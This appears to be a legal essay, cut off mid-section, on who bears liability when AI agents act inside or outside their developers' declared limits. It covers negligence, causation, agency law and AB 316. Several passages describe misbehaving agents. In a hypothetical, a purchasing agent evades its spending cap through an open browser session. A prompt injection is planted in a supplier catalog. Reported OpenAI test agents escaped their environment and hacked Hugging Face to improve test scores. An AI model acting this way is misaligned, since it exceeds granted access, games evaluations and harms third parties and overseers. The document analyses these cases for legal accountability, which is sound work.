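# Who Is Liable When AI Agents Act Inside or Outside Their Declared Limits

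## What are an AI agent's declared limits?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. It uses tools such as a web browser, an email account, a company's files or a payment card. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares a language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which acts toward a goal by itself. A chatbot's mistake usually harms nobody until a person acts on it, but an agent may have mistakenly paid for an order or deleted a file before anyone checks its work.

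The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. These are often two companies, because an agent consists of a model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to browsers, files and other tools. The user is the person or business that puts the agent to work. A deployer is a business that offers the agent to others, as an airline might offer a booking agent to its passengers. A third party is someone who neither built nor used the agent but is harmed by it. In one scenario from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), the third parties are suppliers, because a purchasing agent looking for the lowest price agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay.

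Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever is responsible, even if the two never had a contract. It also gives people a reason to be careful. According to Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, a developer may skip a safety investment if it expects liability claims to cost less. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. A product defect is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that leaves a product less safe than the law requires.

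Few American precedents settle how these rules divide a loss between an agent's developer and its user, as Eastland reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The division is harder because both shape the agent's behavior. One possible starting point is what the developer said the agent could do. An agent's declared limits are the tasks, settings, permissions and supervision for which its developer says it is fit.

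### Where developers declare limits

No current agent comes with a single authoritative list of its limits. A careful user has to piece them together from several kinds of material, which different departments at the developer probably wrote for different purposes.

Product documentation states an agent's limits most directly. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for a browser extension that lets the AI model Claude click and type on websites, strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information or enter work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, since a user who is offline may be unable to stop one that goes wrong. Developers also publish system cards, reports on how they tested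 a model and what risks they found. These usually describe the model's behavior in tests more than the jobs a customer may safely give it. Microsoft's transparency note for its Copilot assistant (2026) comes closer to stating what the product is fit for, because it has a section headed "Intended uses".

Usage policies are rules that the user accepts as a condition of service. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to automate stock trading, or to automate decisions about credit, jobs, housing or insurance without human involvement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations in areas such as medicine, law and hiring before anyone relies on them. For machinery that could injure people, it requires the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, to enforce limits on speed, force,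 temperature and the like. Such limits are much stronger than a written rule because they hold even when the model malfunctions and the user hasn't read the policy.

Technical permissions, which determine what folders, websites and accounts the software lets the agent reach, are limits of this stronger kind, at least in principle. But they can cover less than a user may think. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, written for a product that works across a user's files and apps, explains that Claude can reach only the folders the user has connected, and that a safeguard makes it ask before permanently deleting a file. Neither protection applies to "computer use", the mode in which Claude operates the screen directly.

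Approval steps make the agent wait for a person. ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. However, it may sometimes continue without the feedback it asked for, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that purchase size limits serve a similar purpose in shopping agents.

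Users can often loosen approval requirements. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something require human approval by default, but whoever sets up the agent can change this. Cowork offers a "Manually approve" mode, an "Automatically approve" mode in which Claude screens most of its own actions, and a "Skip all approvals" mode in which Anthropic warns that nothing checks them. It is unclear whether the last mode falls within the declared limits, because Anthropic offers it but also advises people to switch to manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo.

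Finally there is marketing, which developers write to widen the range of uses a customer has in mind.

### When the declarations conflict

Anthropic gives two very different descriptions of Claude in Chrome. On the product page, *Claude in Chrome*, it invites customers to use the product for "internal tools, legacy portals, admin consoles, and invoice systems", and to start a workflow and move on while Claude finishes it. On the safety page, it advises against using work accounts with sensitive company data and asks users to stay alert for suspicious behavior. This advice seems hard to follow for the uses on the product page, because an invoice system would likely contain sensitive company data and users can't easily watch a task they have moved on from. The product page does include cautions further down, such as advice to avoid financial transactions.

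The safety page is also inconsistent. Anthropic says Claude is prohibited from "inputting sensitive data", but elsewhere on the page says Claude asks for confirmation before entering sensitive information. The two phrases may cover different data, but a user has no way to tell.

Copilot is the starker example. Microsoft's terms of use (2025) describe it as "for entertainment purposes only", which conflicts with other clauses that cover shopping through Copilot and "Actions", the tasks that Copilot carries out at a user's request. By August 2026, the intended uses in the transparency note included buying products, sending email, scheduling meetings and managing files. Comparing the two documents needs some care because they are ten months apart and the terms exclude some Microsoft 365 products. Microsoft has confirmed that the entertainment wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft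 plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

A limit is a testable description of the conditions under which an agent works acceptably. "Entertainment purposes only" is arguably a disclaimer instead, because it assigns the loss whatever the conditions were. The Copilot terms make the user "solely responsible" for Actions and their consequences, and Anthropic's help pages leave the user responsible for everything Claude does on the user's behalf, including purchases. Merchants write such clauses too. TechSpot reports that Target's terms treat whatever a shopping agent buys as "transactions authorized by you" once the customer has authorized the agent to act. None of these clauses describes when the agent is likely to fail.

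After an accident, a developer can cite its narrowest statement of the agent's limits, while a user can cite the broadest. Any rule that ties liability to declared limits must specify which statement counts.

### Limits and instructions

The developer sets limits for everyone who uses the product, while the user gives instructions for a particular job. Limits and instructions are easy to confuse because an agent that does something unwanted seems to have "exceeded" something in either case.

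Suppose a developer declares an agent fit for orders up to $5,000. If a user asks it to buy gloves for no more than $600 and it spends $800, it has broken the instruction but stayed within the limit. It would exceed the limit by buying a $9,000 dishwasher, even if the user asked for one. Google's automated checkout has both an instruction, the target price the shopper chooses, and a limit set by Google's design, which has the shopper review the purchase before it goes through. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a check that compares each consequential action with the user's original request. That check addresses departures from instructions, so it would presumably allow the dishwasher purchase.

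Instructions also leave a great deal unstated. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must check in, or whether it may hand work to other agents. The price-fixing purchasing agent's instructions are similarly incomplete, since an agreement among buyers could produce the lowest price.

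Even a clear instruction may be hard to prove later. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, a problem bankers discussed in November 2026 (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information shown to each participant in a transaction. These records help reconstruct what happened in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes them as no help to customers whose agents bought something without their approval.

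### The operational design domain

The idea of tying responsibility to declared limits comes from automated driving, where engineers state those limits more rigorously. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which its manufacturer designed it to work. A traffic-jam system, for example, might be designed to work only on divided highways, below 60 kilometers an hour, in daylight and without heavy rain. After a crash, investigators can usually determine whether the car was inside its domain.

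The domain is used alongside a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but at both levels the human must watch the road. At Level 3 the system drives within its domain, but a human must be ready to resume control when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system needs no human on standby within its domain and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a human could. The level is also a declaration, because the manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the system to do.

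An agent's declared limits combine the two ideas. A spending cap or a list of approved suppliers resembles the operational design domain, while a requirement of human review resembles the level, because it sets what the human still has to do. Several statutes on automated driving already use these concepts to move liability away from the person in the car. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes a similar scale for AI agents, based on the principle that whoever has control should bear responsibility.

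### One purchasing agent, four cases

Imagine a developer that sells a purchasing agent to businesses. It declares the agent fit for orders up to $5,000, from suppliers the customer has approved, with a member of the customer's staff reviewing each order before it goes out. A hotel company uses the agent to restock cleaning supplies. In every case below the agent buys an industrial-strength acid cleaner in place of the mild one the hotel wanted, a cleaner uses it in a bathroom, and a guest suffers burns. The guest is the third party. (An injury makes a simpler example than wasted money, since tort law covers purely financial losses less readily.)

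**The agent errs inside its limits.** It confuses two similar product names and places a $3,000 order with an approved supplier. The reviewer sees the order, misses the concentration figure and approves it. The developer and the hotel shared control, because the developer had shaped how the agent matches products to requests and the hotel's employee had the last chance to stop the order. Neither could have predicted this mix-up, but both could have foreseen that kind of mistake. Microsoft, for instance, warns Copilot users that agents may make mistakes or misinterpret instructions, and a review step exists to catch such mistakes.

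**The user loosens the limits.** The hotel finds the reviews tedious, switches them off and raises the cap to $25,000. The agent makes the same mistake in a $20,000 order for all the company's hotels, and nobody reviews it. The hotel had the most control and was in the best position to see the danger, because it removed the safeguard itself. The developer still had some control, because it decided whether users could switch off reviews, what warning they would see and whether they could raise the cap to $25,000. It could also foresee some of the danger, since some customers can be expected to skip approvals if the software lets them.

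**The agent exceeds the cap on its own.** The hotel changes no settings. The agent prepares a $12,000 order, and the ordering tool rejects it. The agent then places the order without review on the supplier's website, where the purchasing manager's browser is still signed in. The hotel had followed the developer's conditions and had little reason to expect this, although it left an account open. The developer controlled the agent's training and chose to enforce the cap only in the ordering tool. It could also have known that agents sometimes do such things. AARP recounts an early episode in which OpenAI's Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and in 2026 agents entered outside computer systems during their developers' tests.

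The case depends on how precisely the developer wrote the limit. If the agent had split the purchase into three $4,000 orders on the same day, each with a reviewer's approval, it would have stayed within a cap of $5,000 per order but exceeded a cap of $5,000 per day.

**An outsider manipulates the agent.** Someone with unwanted stock to sell hides instructions in an approved supplier's catalog page, telling purchasing agents to substitute the acid cleaner and describe it as the mild one. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. The agent formally stays within its limits, since the order costs $3,000, the supplier is on the list, and the reviewer approves a description that looks right.

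The outsider had the most direct control and intended the substitution, but may be impossible to find. The developer controlled how well the agent resisted such attacks and knew of the danger. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser, and reports a success rate below 0.08 percent for Claude in Chrome in internal tests that combined known attack techniques. A rate just under that would still mean about one success in 1,250 attempts, and Anthropic cautions that new kinds of attack may fall outside its tests. The hotel controlled which pages the agent read and what it could buy, and could have learned of the risk from warnings like these, but there was little it could do about it. Anthropic explains in its guidance for Cowork that an injection succeeds only if the agent both reads untrusted material and has the power to do damage. A purchasing agent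 meets both conditions because it has to browse suppliers' catalogs and spend money.

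## When is a developer or user negligent?

Negligence would govern most claims arising from the acid-cleaner cases. The burned guest would have to prove that the company she sues owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is of a kind courts compensate. English and American courts use much the same elements. With an AI agent, the developer and the user can each argue that the other was the careless one.

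### Duty and damage

Someone who is physically injured can usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The hotel clearly owes its guests reasonable care in choosing what its cleaners put on the bathroom floor. The developer never dealt with the guest, but American courts since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) and British courts since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) have held that makers owe a duty of care to people whom a carelessly made product could foreseeably injure. Those cases concerned a car wheel and a bottle of ginger beer, but a court would probably extend the rule to software that selects cleaning products, because a burn is an ordinary physical injury.

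A third party who loses only money, by contrast, usually has no negligence claim in the United States or England unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility toward them. The main negligence provision of the German Civil Code, section 823(1), covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss. These rules exclude much of the harm agents might do, because agents that shop, book and send email will mostly cause financial losses. If purchasing agents collude to underpay suppliers, the suppliers would have to rely on competition law instead.

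### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand set out a rough test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A tug's crew had mishandled some mooring lines in New York Harbor, and a barge broke loose and sank while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss, because keeping an attendant aboard during working hours would have cost little compared with the risk. In his formula, a precaution is due when its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

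B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to mean the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5,000 businesses use the purchasing agent and each places 1,200 orders a year, for a total of 6 million. If nobody checks the orders, one in a million leads to a burn costing $150,000. Human review of an order takes five minutes, costs $2.50 in staff time and catches two-thirds of the dangerous mistakes. The developer could also add an automatic check that compares the hazard label of the product ordered with that of the product requested. This would cost $300,000 a year and catch two-thirds of the dangerous mistakes that reviewers miss.

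| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Yearly loss avoided (P × L) | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hazard check, if customers review every order | $300,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Developer's hazard check, if customers skip half the reviews | $300,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Hotel reviews all 1,200 of its orders | $3,000 | $120 | No |
| Hotel reviews only its 24 orders for chemicals | $60 | $120 | Yes |

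Whether the developer is negligent depends on how its customers behave. If they review every order, burns fall from six a year to two, and the check costs more than it saves. If they skip half the reviews, four burns a year still happen, and the check is worth having. A declared limit such as "staff review every order" helps the developer only if the developer can reasonably expect customers to comply. Its usage records may show how many have switched reviews off.

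The hotel can reasonably stop reviewing orders for towels, at least if burns are the only concern, but not orders for chemicals, which carry all the risk of burns. The case for reviewing chemical orders is even stronger when a chain buys for all its hotels at once, because one mistaken order could burn many more guests and the review still takes only five minutes.

Judges normally ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than asking them to do this arithmetic, but the formula helps explain why some answers are better than others. It is harder to apply to AI agents because nobody knows P well for a new product. The developer can at least count failures across 5,000 customers. At these rates, a single hotel company would wait about 800 years for its first burn, so it mostly has to rely on what the developer tells it.

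The formula also leaves some losses with the victims. If customers review every order and the developer runs the check anyway, guests still suffer about two burns every three years, even though nobody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Strict liability would make someone pay for these burns even without carelessness.

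### What can a user be expected to notice?

The arithmetic assumed that a reviewer can recognize a dangerous order. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, questioned this kind of assumption in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which deals with doctors, financial advisers, drivers and others who rely on AI to make decisions. Under negligence law, such people are expected to anticipate errors and guard against them. But AI errors often don't resemble human ones, and people adopt these systems partly to find patterns they can't see themselves. A doctor who gets a surprising recommendation may have no way to tell a mistake from an insight. People are also limited in how well they can monitor a machine that is usually right.

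Selbst concludes that people injured by AI errors regularly lose their claims, because errors are a statistical certainty built into the technology and no particular user is at fault for any particular error. Courts usually learn over time what careful use of a new technology looks like, but he doubts they will learn this for AI unless legislation requires systems that people can interpret.

How far this applies to the hotel depends on whether a reviewer could spot the error. If the agent confuses two product names, a trained buyer could catch the mistake from the concentration figure on the screen. But even an attentive reviewer would approve the order if a supplier's hidden instructions made the agent describe the acid as a mild cleaner.

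In *Whodunit?*, a 2026 student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson also starts from the user's ignorance but treats it as a reason to excuse the user. He proposes a "negligence shield", under which end users who were merely negligent would not be liable for what an AI does. They would still be liable if they used it recklessly or intentionally to commit a wrong. Pearson argues that AI is too complex and changes too fast for users to foresee its failures, that fear of lawsuits would discourage people from using it, and that a shield would push developers to detect and filter out careless uses. One of his examples is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a defamatory story that an AI made up.

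His main precedent is *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a lawyer filed case citations that Google's Bard had invented. The judge called the mistake negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but imposed no sanctions because the lawyer had acted in good faith. The case is weak support for a rule of tort law because the judge was deciding whether to punish a lawyer. Good faith matters to that decision, but ordinarily not to whether an injured person should be compensated.

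The larger problem is that the shield leaves the guest with only the developer to sue for a careless mistake. Pearson himself argues that fault is hard to find inside a system this opaque, so she may well recover nothing. The shield also removes the hotel's legal reason to spend $60 a year on reviewing chemical orders. The shield is easier to defend for the blogger than for a hotel company, which buys the agent to save money and can insure itself. Courts would also have to decide when carelessness becomes recklessness, which usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Switching off reviews because they are tedious sounds merely careless, but doing so after reading a warning that nothing else checks the agent is closer to recklessness.

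### Unpredictable behavior and foreseeable harm

A developer can't defend itself just by showing that nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent did, because courts don't require the details to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked a lamp in, causing an unexpected explosion. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Similarly, a developer might be unable to predict that its agent would get around a spending cap through an open browser session, but it could still foresee that an agent might look for some way around an obstacle, and that unreviewed purchases of chemicals could hurt people.

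England has the most developed official account of how this reasoning applies to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the panel's view of unintended harm. The statement doesn't bind judges, but lawyers expect it to influence them.

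The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It says much depends on the AI's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how much people supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, which quotes these passages, concludes that a developer's risk of liability grows as its system can do more without human input. This makes sense because, with less supervision, there are fewer other people whose carelessness could have caused the harm.

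The exception for unforeseeable acts should be read narrowly. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the UKJT's draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which covered an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited user control. If unpredictability alone were an excuse, the developer of any technology that met this definition would be excused. The words "of the kind" prevent this, much as the foreseeability of burns prevented the defendant from being excused in *Hughes*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel's position changed little between the draft and the final version.

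Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UKJT found developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. When one company builds the model and another builds the purchasing agent, the agent's builder is probably more exposed to liability, because it knew what work the agent would do and chose how much to leave unsupervised.

Developers' own warnings make foreseeability easier to prove. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that no industry has documented its foreseeable risks as loudly as AI has, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor. Defense lawyers will answer that the warnings show the companies took the dangers seriously. Similarly, a developer that declares its agent unfit for unreviewed orders has told customers how to stay safe, but has also admitted knowing what could happen if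 they ignore the limit.

### Does the user's act break the chain of causation?

The guest must also show that she would not have been injured if the developer or user had been careful. With a conventional machine, an engineer can often show that a guard would have stopped the blade. Better training would only have made the agent's error less likely, and it may be impossible to say whether it would have prevented this one. Causation is easier to prove when a hazard check was missing, because an expert can run the same order through such a check and see whether it raises an alarm. Claimants will therefore probably focus on missing checks, loose permissions and poor warnings rather than on how the developer trained the model.

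If the hotel has switched off reviews, the developer can argue that the hotel's choice broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the burn. Courts accept this argument when the later act was extraordinary, but generally reject it when that act was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. A developer that provides a switch for turning off reviews would struggle to argue that a customer's use of it was extraordinary. Its argument would be stronger if the hotel had modified the software to bypass a fixed cap.

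Deliberate wrongdoing by an outsider breaks the chain of causation more readily. The UKJT concluded that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for its misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer or deployer "had the power to prevent the misuse" and should have done so. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. Pearson notes that an American judge made a similar remark in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), saying that a software vendor would not be liable for discrimination if a customer had intentionally manipulated its product to discriminate.

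The developer could be found negligent over the hidden instructions in the supplier's catalog, depending on the defenses it used. It knew about prompt injection and had some power to prevent it, but no known defense stops every attack. If it had used the best defenses available, a court would probably blame only the outsider. If it had shipped a purchasing agent with no defenses, the attack would be the sort of event that a careful developer should have anticipated.

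### How comparative fault divides the loss

Often the carelessness of both companies will have caused the burn. Comparative fault then divides the damages according to each party's share of responsibility. Suppose a jury sets the guest's damages at $150,000 and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the hotel for switching off reviews and 40 percent to the developer for leaving out the hazard check. The hotel's share is $90,000 and the developer's is $60,000.

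The amount the guest can collect from each company depends on where she sues. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so she loses $60,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either company, which must then try to recover the other's share. English law generally follows the second approach. American states differ. California, for example, uses joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and several liability for pain and suffering. A contract that makes the user "solely responsible" for the agent's actions may settle which company ultimately pays, but it can't take away the claim of a guest who never agreed to it.

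A claimant's own fault also reduces her award. English lawyers call this partial defense contributory negligence, and the UKJT sees no reason why it should not apply to AI. Its examples are a user who ignores instructions and warnings, or who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. If the hotel sued the developer over the $20,000 it had wasted on the wrong cleaner, its decision to switch off reviews would reduce what it recovered. That decision would not reduce the guest's damages, because she had no part in it. In England, contributory negligence cannot defeat a claim completely. Most American states bar claimants whose share of the fault reaches about half, and a few still bar anyone who was negligent at all.

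### California bars the defense that the AI acted alone

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents both the developer and the hotel from arguing in their defense that the agent did it. Its key provision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI in question. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

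Under AB 316, a developer can't argue that the agent, rather than the developer, was responsible, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent doing such a thing. A claimant still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The result is much the same in English law, even without a statute, because an AI is not a legal person there and the UKJT looks to the decisions of the people around it.

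### The Hugging Face lawsuits

AB 316 soon came up in a dispute. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, its agents left their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports an allegation that roughly 700 agents took part and reached parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's live services. According to the complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), the agents were after data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

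Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It brings the claim through the state's Unfair Competition Law, on the basis that the nonprofit had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It seeks an order against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

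LASST's anti-hacking claim against OpenAI requires *knowing* access, whereas in a negligence case it would be enough that OpenAI *should* have known. AB 316 may stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove that anyone knew about the access. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes the allegation as OpenAI knowing that hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Hugging Face could try a negligence claim itself, although it might have trouble recovering purely financial costs.

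LASST also lists other break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software, that came to light only after July. This earlier break-in would not show that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable unless OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the RubyGems break-in before it ran the July tests.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards and calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. This reply would be weak in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners argued that few tugs carried radios, and Hand rejected the argument because a whole industry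 can lag behind what is reasonable. If every lab has seen its agents misbehave, no lab can easily claim that it was surprised when its own agents did.

Both suits are recent, and OpenAI contests them. Even if they succeed, they will do little to settle how to divide a loss between a developer and a user, because OpenAI was both.

### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration has made existing law central to its AI safety policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that liability works better than new rules. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, Eastland reports,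 and on October 9 his new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations and that state tort law could hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The UKJT reached a similar view of English law. But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which suggests he thinks this flexibility has limits.

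Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is also unsettled whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

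The two sides are partly discussing different harms. Negligence law can mostly handle a burned hotel guest's claim, although the proof may be expensive. It is much weaker for purely financial losses and for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, and the hacking laws have the separate problem of intent. Bessent's argument also depends on developers expecting to pay, and while so few courts have ruled, a developer could reasonably guess that it won't have to.

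Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to address hacking. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as creating both civil and criminal liability. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

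The Hawley–Murphy bill divides responsibility roughly as negligence does, with each party answering for the part it controlled, but its standard is recklessness, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc says developers must put "reasonable limits" on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. The difference could decide a case like Hugging Face, because a developer that ran hacking tests without its usual safeguards, sincerely believing that the test environment would contain the model, may have been careless without being reckless.

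## Does the law of employees and representatives fit AI agents?

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, is an obvious place to look for rules about an AI agent that exceeds its cap. It depends more on whether those people stayed within the limits of the job, whereas a negligence claim depends on how careful each company was. Lawyers call the person who acts the "agent" and the person they act for the "principal", but "representative" is a clearer word for a human agent.

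American courts would have to borrow these rules by analogy. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can't be agents in the legal sense. The sentence begins with "at present", which Kolt takes to mean that better technology could change the rule.

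### Does the purchase bind the hotel?

A representative has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. A human buyer whose employer allows orders up to $5,000 has no actual authority to place one for $12,000. The order may still bind the employer through apparent authority, which exists when the seller reasonably believes the buyer has authority and the employer did something to create that belief. Giving someone the job of purchasing manager is usually enough. A private spending limit doesn't help the employer if the seller had no way of knowing about it.

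Suppose the buyer is instead the purchasing agent that got around its cap through the manager's open browser session. It had no actual authority to place the order, since the hotel allowed only $5,000 and the ordering tool had just rejected the order. But the order came from an account the hotel had opened, so the supplier could probably ship the goods and demand payment. The answer might be different if the order was very unusual for that customer, such as a ten-year supply of acid cleaner.

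If a human buyer ignored the hotel's instructions, the hotel could sue the buyer for its loss. If the purchase didn't bind the hotel, the supplier could sue the buyer, because people who claim to act for someone else implicitly promise that they have the authority. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and it owns nothing, so the loss stays with the hotel or the supplier unless the developer has to pay.

Declared limits could affect apparent authority, because a supplier that knows about a cap can't reasonably believe that a larger order is authorized. Knowing the developer's published $5,000 cap wouldn't be enough if customers can raise it, because the supplier would need to know which cap this hotel had set. The supplier would also need to know that an AI agent was placing the order.

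A model law from the United Nations leads to much the same result without treating software as a representative. The UN's commission on international trade law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for countries to enact, and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and here these mostly point to the hotel. Nearly every American state already has a related rule in its version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed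 the terms.

Under an optional Article 8, the supplier can't rely on an agent's action if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel didn't expect it. The hotel could argue that it had no reason to expect an agent to get around a cap, although a developer's warnings about mistakes would weaken that argument. Even if the argument succeeded, the exception would fail because nothing about the order would have made the supplier suspicious. The exception would probably apply against a supplier that hid instructions for purchasing agents in its catalog, because that supplier would know the hotel wanted a mild cleaner.

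*Agentic commerce*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show the intent that a contractual promise requires. The argument is weak when a hotel asks an agent for cleaning supplies, but stronger when a user tells an agent to make $1 million. If courts accepted it, however, sellers would bear the risk of vague instructions that they never saw. Article 7 avoids this by making the user's state of mind irrelevant to attribution.

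The model law only links an action to a person. UNCITRAL left liability to other law, and the model law doesn't affect any claim the hotel might have against the developer. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further by covering suppliers' liability to third parties, but they deal with consumers' assistants and don't bind courts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was still a draft in May 2026.

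### Detours and frolics

The burned guest had no part in the purchase, so authority to buy matters less to her than vicarious liability. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer took all reasonable care.

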